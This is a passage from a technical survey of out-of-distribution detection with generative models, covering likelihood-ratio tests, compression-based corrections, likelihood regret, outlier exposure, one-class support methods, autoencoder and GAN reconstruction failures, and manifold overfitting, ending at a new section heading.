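The dispute so far is about whether one model's density is right. A third view holds that a single density isn't enough to determine where an input came from, because a detector has to decide whether the training distribution $p$ or some other distribution $q$ produced it. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend this view and trace it to Bishop, who described the problem as a choice between two distributions in 1994.

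### A test between two hypotheses

If both distributions are known, the best score is the likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio misses the fewest OOD inputs of any test with the same false-alarm rate. This holds at every threshold, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

The two Gaussians of the entropy example show the difference this makes. The training data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data have half the standard deviation. The log ratio works out as

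$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = 1.5\,\|x\|^2 - 2{,}129$$

The ratio averages about +2,479 nats for genuine samples (standard deviation about 118) and about −977 for unfamiliar ones (standard deviation about 29). It separates the two groups perfectly, although $p(x)$ alone ranks the unfamiliar samples above the genuine ones.

Bishop's rule of thresholding the density is the special case in which $q$ is constant. Dividing by a constant doesn't change a ranking, so the rule is equivalent to testing against a uniform alternative. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the likelihood is the optimal detector when the OOD data are uniform.

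For images, however, uniform data are random pixels. A uniform distribution gives every image exactly 8 bits per dimension, so the log ratio is 8 minus the model's score. With the 2018 Glow figures, the log ratio is 4.5 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs, 5.6 for house numbers and −7.8 for random pixels. Glow's result is then unsurprising, because Bishop's rule tests for the difference between photographs and noise, which it detects very well, and house numbers are even less like noise than photographs are.

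The uniform alternative also explains Le Lan and Dinh's result that density rankings depend on the coordinates. A distribution that is uniform over pixel values is not uniform over light intensities, so when someone thresholds a density, the image encoding determines which uniform distribution serves as the alternative.

### Where the entropy goes

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use their entropy decomposition to explain why ratios help. Let $r$ be the model that stands in for the alternative. The average log ratio on unfamiliar data from $q$ is

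$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy of $q$ appears in both average log-likelihoods and cancels, but $r$ should then fit the unfamiliar data at least about as well as it fits the training data.

The cancellation alone is not enough, because it also happens when $r$ is uniform. In that case $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)$ is a constant minus the entropy of $q$, so the ratio still depends on the entropy. A ratio removes the problem only if $r$, like $p$, gives simple images a high likelihood and complex ones a low likelihood.

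### Cancelling what all images share

Nobody knows the true alternative, so each method needs a substitute. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) train a second model on corrupted training data and divide the original model's likelihood by the second model's. They assume that an input consists of a background part and an independent meaningful part, so the likelihoods of the two parts multiply. Replacing a random 10% to 20% of an input's values destroys most of the meaningful structure but keeps the background statistics. If both models fit the background equally well, its likelihood cancels in the ratio.

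With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The group mainly wanted to identify bacteria from short fragments of DNA, where most of the species in a real sample may be unknown. They trained a model on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, a crude statistic that does little to identify the bacterium it came from. The ratio was less sensitive to this share and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, which was better than any other method they tried but still far from reliable.

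The image results are harder to interpret because of their comparison with a classifier trained to separate clean images of clothing from corrupted ones. A perfect classifier would give the same ratio as two perfect density models, but this one scored 0.455 against MNIST, worse than guessing. Digits resemble neither clean nor corrupted clothing, so training doesn't constrain the classifier or the two densities on digits. The ratio probably works because two similar networks extrapolate to digits in nearly the same way and their errors cancel. The log ratios for digits cluster around zero, as this explanation predicts.

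Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, need no second network. They found that the likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10 closely track how well an ordinary image compressor shrinks each picture, with correlations of −0.9 or stronger. A lossless compressor is itself a kind of probability model, because a picture that takes $n$ bits to store corresponds to a probability of $2^{-n}$. Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

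$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A higher score means a more unusual input. In the example below, the first column of numbers shows Glow's averages from the 2018 experiments. The compressed sizes are invented for illustration.

| Image | Model, bits per dimension | Compressed size (invented) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 5.00 | −1.54 |
| House number | 2.39 | 3.60 | −1.21 |
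| Flat grey image | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The model needs fewer bits than the compressor for both photographs and house numbers, but it saves more on photographs, so the house number now looks more unusual. The flat image, which had the highest likelihood, has the most unusual score.

With Glow and FLIF, a modern compressor, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. But the compressor serves as the alternative, and the result can depend on which one is used. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC with Glow was 0.997 using FLIF, 0.841 using PNG and 0.493 using JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues also took their in-distribution scores from training images, which makes detection look easier than it is. With Glow, their score slightly separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images, with an AUROC of 0.618.

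Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the comparison on test images and added a third substitute, a model of images in general. They trained one network on 80 Million Tiny Images, fine-tuned a copy on the in-distribution data, and used the ratio of the two likelihoods. These are the AUROCs for a Glow model with different alternatives:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | None | PNG | Glow on Tiny Images | PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images |
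|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of nine pairs | | 0.613 | 0.730 | 0.857 | 0.532 |

The PNG correction made detection worse for models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where the plain likelihood already worked. Schirrmeister et al. say that neither Ren et al. nor Serrà et al. had reported such a test.

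In the last column, the two networks differ in design. PixelCNN++ fits the training data, CIFAR photographs, much better than Glow does, but its advantage is smaller on the unfamiliar house numbers, which breaks the condition on $r$. A ratio of two Glows avoids this problem because both have the same bias towards smooth images. The short-sighted PixelCNN whose likelihood removed the contribution of texture works for a similar reason.

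A general collection will include some pictures like the training data, but in principle this does no harm. Kliger and Fleishman (2018), in *Novelty Detection with GAN*, use an identity from earlier work to show why. If the alternative is a mixture of novel data (a share $\pi$) and training data, then

$$\frac{\pi\,q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}{p(x)} = \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + (1-\pi)$$

which ranks inputs exactly as $q(x)/p(x)$ does.

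A more relevant alternative should work better than a general one, and a small experiment on brain scans supports this. Schirrmeister and colleagues treated one type of MRI scan as familiar and three other types as unfamiliar. The plain likelihood scored 0.533 and the ratio to the Tiny Images model scored 0.683. The ratio to a model of all four scan types scored 0.783, but that model had been trained on the unfamiliar types it was meant to help detect.

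### Likelihood regret

These ratios do not transfer well to VAEs. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) found that the corrupted-data ratio scored only 0.265 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and that the PNG correction scored 0.032 against random pixels, which the plain likelihood detects perfectly. A VAE encodes every image as a short code, which also narrows the range of its likelihoods. Random pixels score only 1.9 bits per dimension worse than photographs under their VAE, compared with 5.3 under Glow. PNG can't compress random pixels, so the correction subtracts about 8 bits per dimension from their score and much less from a photograph's, which more than cancels the 1.9-bit difference.

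Their replacement compares the VAE with itself. For each test image:

1. Run the encoder, which outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over codes, and compute the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, or the mean and variance directly, to make the bound for this one image as high as possible.
3. Take the improvement as the score. A large improvement, or "regret", marks the image as unfamiliar.

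The AUROC rose from 0.201 to 0.988 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The CIFAR-10 result fell to 0.195 when the decoder could change too, because a flexible enough decoder can fit any single image.

Xiao and colleagues interpret regret as a likelihood ratio, but this interpretation is strained. The decoder and the distribution over codes stay fixed, so the model's true log-likelihood for the image stays the same, and both terms in the regret are lower bounds on it. The gap between each bound and the likelihood is the error in the encoder's Gaussian over codes, so regret measures how much of that error a little tuning can remove. This avoids the entropy problem, since the likelihood itself cancels, but it involves no second distribution. Regret detects when the encoder is working on images unlike those it was trained on.

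### Training with outliers

Instead of dividing by an alternative, one can train the model against it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ on pairs of images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from Tiny Images, after removing the CIFAR pictures from the latter. The added loss is

$$\max\{0,\; N - \ln p(x_{\text{in}}) + \ln p(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

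where $N$ is the number of pixels. It falls to zero once the outlier's log-likelihood is at least one nat per pixel below the photograph's. The AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758, and the average over eight kinds of unfamiliar image from 0.658 to 0.837.

Schirrmeister and colleagues used the ratio itself to build a different loss, treating it as the output of a classifier that should recognise Tiny Images as outliers. After this training, the plain likelihood reached 0.955 against SVHN and 0.849 against CIFAR-100, and dividing by the general model made little further difference on CIFAR-100. Training had already built the comparison into the density, so it is no longer simply an estimate of how CIFAR-10 photographs are distributed.

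The outliers used in training don't have to resemble the inputs a detector will later receive. Hendrycks and colleagues found that exposing a house-number classifier to natural photographs helped it detect emojis. But variety matters. Noisy copies of the training images worked poorly as outliers for complex data, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

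### Who chooses the alternative?

An obvious objection is that these methods bring in outside knowledge of what counts as unusual. The 2018 experiments tested whether a model trained only on photographs could recognise something else, and a detector with access to millions of other pictures has an easier task. The less demanding methods also rely on outside knowledge. Ren and colleagues chose their corruption rate using other unfamiliar data, such as letters from NotMNIST for the clothing model. Image compressors contain decades of engineering knowledge about what pictures look like, and Kim and Yoon's method of adding noise depends on an encoder trained on ImageNet.

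A bad choice of alternative can also be worse than none. In the Gaussian example, suppose the unfamiliar data have twice the standard deviation of the training data instead of half. Their log ratio is then about +16,300, compared with +2,479 for genuine samples, so the test rates them as far more normal. A test using the plain density would have flagged all of them.

Zhang and Wischik reply that every detector involves a choice of alternative, since thresholding a density makes that choice implicitly. They show that even a common rule for classifiers, which flags inputs whose predicted labels are uncertain, is equivalent to a likelihood ratio against a particular alternative, although they can't say what that distribution looks like. But almost any score $s(x)$ becomes a likelihood ratio if one defines the alternative as proportional to $p(x)e^{s(x)}$, so fitting the framework is no evidence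 that a method works. Kliger and Fleishman make the stronger point that nobody can build a generator of novel data without examples or some knowledge of them. No test is best against every alternative, and a stated assumption can at least be criticized. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find one alternative that works for many kinds of unfamiliar data.

Researchers still use the approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the test to the features of each pixel in an image. It estimates the ratio with a classifier and uses outlier exposure to supply the alternative. In language, *FLatS* (2023) uses public text such as Wikipedia as the alternative, and *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses Zhang and Wischik's framework.

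Diffusion models have the same trouble with plain likelihoods, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), but detectors built on them have mostly relied on how accurately the model reconstructs an input. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) note in *DUO* that this signal can also fail, because a diffusion model can reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as or better than familiar ones. They combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, and report an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest earlier methods.

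## The view that modelling the support is enough, and what it hides

A detector based on reconstruction error measures only whether an input lies close to where the training data lie, so it needs neither a density nor an alternative distribution. Its proponents hold that detection requires nothing more. They argue that if the source of CIFAR-10 could never produce a picture of a house number, an accurate model of what it can produce is enough to detect one, and it doesn't matter which photographs have higher density.

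### An easier problem than density

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. Estimating a density to find the support seems to do this, because a density assigns a number to every point, while the support only divides the space in two. The density also may not exist. If images vary in only 30 directions around each point, they lie on a surface that has no volume in the space of 3,072 pixel values, so no ordinary density over that space can describe them, although the surface is still a well-defined set.

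Defining outliers by support also avoids the coordinate problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised, because an invertible map can't move an input from outside the support to inside it. Yoon and colleagues therefore concentrate on inputs outside the support, which they treat as outliers in the strict sense. They argue that most of the OOD inputs researchers care about are outside it, and cite a classifier that separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly. But two distributions can be easy to separate even if their supports overlap, as the example of the overlapping Gaussians showed.

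Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, turned Vapnik's advice into an algorithm, the one-class support vector machine. The user chooses a fraction $\nu$, and the algorithm finds a simple region that new inputs from the same source should miss with a probability of about $\nu$ at most. It maps each input $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in a feature space and finds a plane that separates the training examples from the origin. With $n$ examples, the objective is

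$$\min_{w,\,\rho}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \;-\; \rho \;+\; \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\; \rho - w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\}$$

Here $w$ sets the direction of the plane and $\rho$ its offset. An input counts as familiar if its score $w\cdot\Phi(x)$ is at least $\rho$. The first term keeps the region simple, the second pushes the plane towards the data, and the third adds a penalty for each training example left outside.

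The last two terms determine the role of $\nu$. If $k$ examples are outside, raising $\rho$ by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the second term by $\delta$ and raises the third by $k\delta/(\nu n)$, so the objective falls as long as $k$ is below $\nu n$. With 10,000 training images and $\nu = 0.05$, the plane therefore stops moving when about 500 images are outside.

Nobody has to compute $\Phi(x)$ itself, because the score depends only on a kernel $k(x, y)$, which measures the similarity of two inputs:

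$$w\cdot\Phi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i, x), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha_i \leq \frac{1}{\nu n}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i = 1$$

With the usual Gaussian kernel, the score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training examples. At $\nu = 1$, the constraints force every weight to equal $1/n$, and the score is an ordinary kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. At smaller $\nu$, examples well inside the region get zero weight, so the solution depends only on examples at the boundary or beyond it.

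The region that a one-class support vector machine finds estimates a level set, the set of points where the density exceeds some threshold. Of all the regions that hold 95% of the mass, the level set is the smallest. If a region included a sparse spot and left out a denser one, swapping pieces of equal mass between them would shrink it. So for any $\nu$ above zero, the machine estimates the same region that Bishop's rule accepts, but without estimating the density. This region lacks the support's invariance to changes of coordinates, because "smallest" refers to volume, which depends on the coordinates. Kliger and Fleishman likewise group one-class methods with level-set methods, which assume that novel inputs are spread uniformly.

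A Gaussian kernel guarantees sensible behaviour very far from the data. Every bump fades to zero there, so the score falls below $\rho$ and the detector rejects the input. Closer to the data, distances between images, measured on raw pixels, can mislead the detector. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the photographs. The average squared distance between two random photographs is $2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$. The average of all the photographs is a greyish blur, not a real photograph, yet its average squared distance from a random photograph is only half that, $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$.

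Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replace the fixed kernel with a neural network that they train specifically for anomaly detection. Their method, Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), packs the training examples into a small sphere in the network's output space. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\phi_W(x_i) - c\big\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|W\|^2$$

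where $\phi_W$ is the network with weights $W$, $c$ is a fixed centre and $\lambda$ controls the size of the weights. The score of a new input is its distance from $c$.

The objective has a useless solution, in which the network outputs $c$ for every input and the sphere shrinks to a point. To prevent this, the method uses layers without bias terms, because a bias would let the network produce a constant output, and unbounded activation functions, because a saturated unit can act as a bias. These restrictions stop the network from accepting every input, but it can still map some kinds of unfamiliar image close to $c$, because the objective contains only training images.

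### Distance from a learned surface

An autoencoder is a network with two parts. An encoder $f$ compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the input from that code. Training minimises the average reconstruction error over the training examples, usually

$$\ell(x) = \big\|x - g(f(x))\big\|^2$$

If the code has $m$ numbers, the decoder's outputs form a surface with at most $m$ dimensions. The error at $x$ can't be smaller than the squared distance from $x$ to the nearest point of that surface, and it is close to this bound if the encoder picks a good code. When the surface follows the data, a low error should mean that $x$ lies near the support.

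Changing coordinates can change a point's distance from the support, but not whether the point lies inside it. The sensor's readings lie between 0 and 10, so readings of 12 and −2 are both impossible, and each is 2 away from the support. If the engineer records $e^x$ instead, the first distance becomes about 140,000 and the second less than 1. Both points are still outside the support, but a threshold on distance could now flag one and miss the other. A detector would need the exact boundary of the support to give the same answers in every coordinate system.

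### Low error where there were no data

An autoencoder's training loss is an average over training examples, so its reconstruction error on other inputs doesn't affect the loss. Energy-based training produces negative samples, and when these land away from the data, training raises the energy there. An autoencoder has no such mechanism, and no normalising constant limits how many inputs it can reconstruct well.

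The simplest example of this is a linear autoencoder. Suppose the data lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The best linear encoder and decoder project every point onto the infinite line through that segment. The point (1000, 1000) therefore has zero reconstruction error, while (0.5, 0.6), which is far closer to the data, has a positive error. Bouman and Heskes (2025) analyse how linear autoencoders extrapolate in this way in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, and show in experiments on tables and images that non-linear autoencoders can also perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data.

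Yoon and colleagues call this outlier reconstruction. Their autoencoder, trained on MNIST digits, accurately reproduced a blank image, fragments of digits and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. It failed to reproduce a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy every input. These are its AUROCs when the reconstruction error is the score:

| Images scored by the MNIST autoencoder | AUROC |
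|---|---|
| Digits with the top or bottom half blanked out | 0.523 |
| Top of one digit joined to the bottom of another | 0.761 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.885 |
| Images of a single grey level | 0.934 |
| Random pixels | 1.00 |

An autoencoder can therefore reproduce an unfamiliar character well enough to look right and still have a somewhat larger error on it than on a digit. The failure was much worse when the training set was CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.175 for house numbers and 0.006 for images of a single grey level, while random pixels still scored 1.0. The 2018 likelihood experiments showed the same pattern. Simple images are also easy to reconstruct, and since this autoencoder has no density, the reversal can't be purely a matter of typical sets or entropy in a density.

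Yoon and colleagues attribute outlier reconstruction to several properties of smooth networks. When the data form separate clusters, a continuous decoder must also produce points between them, and those points can have lower reconstruction errors than some genuine data. The network also seems to rebuild an image part by part, whether or not the parts belong together, which would explain why it reconstructs half digits and mismatched halves well. When the group left one digit out of training and used it as the outlier, the AUROC was 0.902 for an 8 but only 0.537 for a 9, possibly because a 4 laid over a 7 already looks much like a 9. It was 0.131 for a 1, which is little more than a stroke found in many other digits.

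Shortening the code reduced this problem only up to a point, even though a shorter code might be expected to leave no room for unfamiliar shapes. For the missing 9, the AUROC rose from 0.525 with a code of 32 numbers to 0.825 with 8, then fell to 0.626 with 2. The best length could not have been found from the training digits alone, because comparing lengths requires images of the missing digit.

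Particle physicists met the problem in a setting where they can't know in advance what the unfamiliar data will look like. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, describes it in terms of three sets. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the support of the familiar background, $\mathcal{S}$ the support of the signal that a search hopes to find, and $\mathcal{E}$ the region where the autoencoder's error is below the threshold. Training makes $\mathcal{E}$ cover $\mathcal{B}$. Detection also requires $\mathcal{E}$ to stay clear of $\mathcal{S}$, and training does nothing to ensure it. Every signal event in

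$$(\mathcal{S}\cap\mathcal{E})\setminus\mathcal{B}$$

lies outside the support of the background and still passes as background.

The collaboration, which runs an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, tested this on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The background jets came from pairs of top quarks. The signal was a hypothetical "semivisible" jet, in which some of the particles are dark matter and escape the detector. An autoencoder compressed eight measurements of each jet's shape, energy and mass to six numbers. Its AUROC rose early in training, then fell as it reconstructed the background better, and settled near 0.5. Compressing to between two and five numbers gave similar results.

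A real search could not use the mid-training peak in detection performance, because knowing when to stop requires examples of the signal. The later decline is also direct evidence against the assumption behind the method, because the network was still getting better at modelling the background, as measured by its training objective, while it was getting worse at detection.

### Two models with the same support

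Even if someone found the exact support, it would be only a set, with no information about how often its members occur.

Suppose 99% of the road photographs from a source show daytime and 1% show night. Model A reproduces these proportions, and Model B reverses them. Within each kind of scene, both models match the source's distribution exactly. The two models have the same support, so a support test gives the same result for every image under either model. It also accepts every image that either model generates.

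Yet 100 samples from A would contain about one night scene, and 100 samples from B about 99. A driving simulator built on B would be useless for studying ordinary traffic. A support test would also fail to detect a clock fault that made a car's camera record almost nothing but night scenes, because each image is possible and only the frequency of night scenes is wrong. Under model A, the chance of at least nine night scenes in ten independent photographs is about $10^{-17}$, so counting them would reveal the fault almost at once.

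Average likelihood registers the difference between the models, though faintly. On photographs from the source, B scores lower than A by

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 0.98\,\ln 99 \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

This is about as small as the penalty for a model that puts 99% of its mass on noise.

Density at a single point doesn't show how often each kind of input occurs either. In Le Lan and Dinh's image, black and white pixels had the same density, although black was far more common.

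A defender of support methods can fairly answer that detection never required frequencies. If the purpose is to reject images that the source can't produce, accepting a rare night scene is correct, and rejecting it with a density threshold would be a mistake. Vapnik's advice applies here, but not when someone uses the model to generate data, estimate a risk or notice a change in a stream of inputs.

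An estimate of the support from examples also depends on how often each kind of image occurs. A kind of image with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from a training set of 10,000 images about 37% of the time, and the training set will then contain no evidence that it belongs in the support. A one-class support vector machine with $\nu = 0.05$ may leave out up to 5% of its training images, so it could discard all the night scenes as outliers if they are sparse enough. At the other extreme, a model such as Glow gives every possible image positive density, so a Glow trained on photographs and a Glow trained on house numbers have the same support in the strict sense. To get a useful set from either model, one has to choose a threshold on density or mass and exclude the regions that fall below it.

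Even a perfect support test could not tell the wide Gaussian from the narrow one, because both have the whole space as their support.

### Off the surface

Some generators make their support explicit. The generator $G$ of a GAN turns a short random code $z$ into an image, so everything it can produce lies on a surface with no more dimensions than the code. This surface has no volume in pixel space. We can define a density along the surface, but the model assigns no density to points off it. Yoon and colleagues point out that the same is true of normalising flows that learn a surface together with a density on it.

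Nearly every real image lies at least slightly off the surface, so a detector has to bring it there first by finding the code whose output is closest:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|$$

If the detector then scores the image by the density at $G(z^*)$, it can't distinguish inputs that share a nearest point. Suppose the surface is the horizontal axis of a plane, with a standard Gaussian density along it. The points (0, 0.1) and (0, 1000) both project to (0, 0), the densest point on the axis, so both get the best possible score. The detector also needs the input's distance from the surface and a rule for weighing that distance against the density.

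Many people have assumed that a GAN that produces excellent samples must have captured the surface on which the training images lie. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested this on several strong models, including StyleGAN-XL. For each image, they drew about 500 samples from the GAN, took the code of the closest one and improved it by gradient descent. They repeated this search about four times.

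As a control, they ran the search on images that the GAN had generated, and it typically recovered them almost exactly. The search failed on training images. Given a photograph of a bird, StyleGAN-XL returned a realistic picture of a different bird, and errors were generally about ten times as large for training images as for generated ones. The surface seems to miss most of the training images it was supposed to pass through. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable code exists, but the control makes a weak search an unlikely explanation.

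A StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of blue herons reconstructed many sports cars with the same error as herons, and some house numbers and single-colour images with a lower error. Although the GAN could generate only herons, the closest point on its surface to almost any picture preserved that picture's layout and main colours. For a car, the closest point reproduced the background but not the car itself.

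This suggests why simple images end up closer to the surface. Once the search has matched the broad layout, the remaining error is mostly detail that the GAN can't copy. An image of a heron among reeds has a lot of this detail, so it ends up farther away than a plain blue square, which has none. Distance from the surface then measures how complicated an image is, much as likelihood does.

Friedman and Weiss used house numbers and single-colour images as outliers in a detection test. Most of the GANs did worse than chance, even when the pixel distance was replaced with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares images by their neural network features. A detector that measured only the LPIPS distance to the nearest training image always did better than chance. Memorising the training set therefore approximated the support better than a surface learned by a state-of-the-art generator.

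Distance to the nearest point might be the wrong measure, because it ignores how much of the surface is nearby. Friedman and Weiss illustrate this with a spiral and two points equally far from it. One is in the middle, with several turns of the spiral close by, and the other has only a single stretch near it. A sample with a little noise added is much more likely to land on the first point. To take this into account, they added Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the GAN's output, which spreads the surface into a proper density over all images:

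$$p(x) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(x;\, G(z),\, \sigma^2 I\big)\,p(z)\,dz$$

They estimated this integral by a sampling method that yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood. StyleGAN-XL still did poorly, needing 7.27 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.35 for Glow and 8 for a uniform distribution over all images, even though its samples are far more convincing than Glow's. The heron model gave house numbers and single-colour images a higher likelihood than test photographs of herons. Among those photographs, the ones with large flat areas had the highest likelihood. The training images also failed a typicality test, because their average log-likelihood fell outside the range for the GAN's own samples.

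The choice of noise probably contributes to this ranking. Friedman and Weiss set $\sigma^2$ to the average squared error per pixel value on training images, the value that fits those images best. A typical training image with 3,072 values then loses $3072/2 = 1{,}536$ nats because of its distance from the surface, while a flat image that the GAN can copy exactly loses nothing. Smaller noise would widen that gap. Adding noise turns the surface into a density but doesn't correct errors in where the surface lies.

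This doesn't prove that surfaces are a bad idea in general. GAN training only compares generated samples with real ones and never measures how far a particular photograph is from the surface, so another method might find a better surface. But a model whose samples all look right hasn't necessarily learned the support, because its surface can avoid impossible images and still miss possible ones.

### Tighter boundaries and better features

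The natural remedy for a region $\mathcal{E}$ that is too large is to train on points just outside the data. Uniformly random points are a poor choice in high dimensions, because they almost never fall near the boundary. Kliger and Fleishman use a GAN to produce better ones, and keep its discriminator, the network that separates real images from generated ones, as the detector. The generator must not be too good. If it matched the data distribution $p^*$ exactly, the best possible discriminator would output

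$$D(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(x) + p_g(x)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every image in the support, where $p_g$ is the generator's density, and it would learn nothing about the edge. They want a generator whose samples fall partly among the data and partly in the sparse regions around them. To get one, they train it to match only the average features of real images. Earlier work had found that samples scattered around the data in this way make a classifier draw tighter boundaries.

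Training a discriminator against generated samples answers the objection that training ignores everything outside the data, but only for regions the generator reaches. Training gives a discriminator no more information about a distant region without samples than it gives an autoencoder. The method is also no longer pure support estimation, because the discriminator learns the ratio of the data density to the generator's density, so the result depends on the generator.

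Another way to tighten the boundary is to limit what the decoder can rebuild. Yoon and colleagues discuss MemAE, an autoencoder that stores patterns from the training data in a memory module to avoid reconstructing outliers. They note that it may then also reconstruct new but genuine inputs poorly. Any detector that describes a set faces this tradeoff between rejecting genuine variation with a boundary drawn tightly around the training examples and admitting unfamiliar inputs with a loose one.

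Better features can ease the tradeoff by changing which inputs count as close. The success of LPIPS with nearest neighbours is an example, and Deep SVDD tries to learn suitable features from the normal data alone. But useful features discard information, so the map from images to features is not invertible and the invariance of support no longer applies. The features of an unfamiliar image can fall among those of familiar ones. Features from a classifier of animals and vehicles, for instance, might keep the outline of a truck but lose the pixel noise that reveals a faulty camera. The detector would then accept an image that lies outside the support in pixel space, and no boundary drawn around the familiar features, however tight, could exclude it.

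## The view that support and density must be modelled together

A support test doesn't measure how often each kind of input occurs, and a density can be highest on images that the model never generates, so several groups model both. Some estimate the surface that the data lie near, then measure an input's distance from the surface separately from the density along the surface. Others add the normalising constant that an autoencoder lacks, which prevents it from reconstructing every input well.

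### Why likelihood can grow without limit on a surface

Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with density $p^*(x_1)$ along it. The model is a density over the whole plane, made of a distribution $q$ along the axis and a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ across it:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = q(x_1)\,\mathcal{N}(x_2;\,0,\,\sigma^2)$$

Every data point has $x_2 = 0$, so the average log-likelihood is

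$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ln p] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ln q(x_1)] - \ln\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

Narrowing the Gaussian raises this without limit, while getting $q$ wrong lowers the expected log-likelihood by only $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$, which is usually a modest fixed amount. The model that reversed the proportions of day and night scenes lost 4.5 nats, and it could recover them by making $\sigma$ 90 times smaller. Images require much less narrowing. If photographs vary in 30 directions out of 3,072, the Gaussian can narrow in the other 3,042, and shrinking $\sigma$ by 0.15% is enough to recover the same 4.5 nats.

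Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) call this manifold overfitting in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*. A manifold is the mathematical term for such a surface. They prove that for any smooth distribution on a surface, whether or not it is the correct one, there is a sequence of full-dimensional densities that approaches that distribution while the density at every point of the surface goes to infinity. A very high likelihood is therefore no evidence that a model has the right distribution along the surface.

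Ordinary overfitting means memorising training examples, and it gives held-out data a low likelihood. Manifold overfitting can persist even with unlimited data, and held-out examples don't reveal it because they lie on the same surface as the training data and get the same high likelihood. Raising the likelihood normally reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. It can't do so here, because any density over the plane gives a line zero mass, which makes the divergence infinite for every such model.

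Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that maximum likelihood would recover the right distribution only by coincidence. The line example doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because at any fixed $\sigma$ the correct $q$ still has the highest likelihood, so maximum likelihood still favours it. The theorem shows that training *can* end with the wrong distribution, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

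In the simplest example, 30% of the data sat at −1 and 70% at 1, but a VAE put only 53% of its probability mass on the positive side. In another, the data lay on a circle and were densest at its right-hand edge. An energy-based model recovered the circle, but its density was highest at the top.

Image files have a fixed number of levels per value, so their likelihood can't become infinite, and real photographs may lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. The group expects a milder version of the problem in both cases, because the true density would still be sharply peaked. There is also support for the premise that images have few directions of variation. In their survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) report that studies of image collections consistently estimate a dimension orders of magnitude below the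 number of pixel values, although a single number may not suit a whole collection.

### Learning the surface before the density

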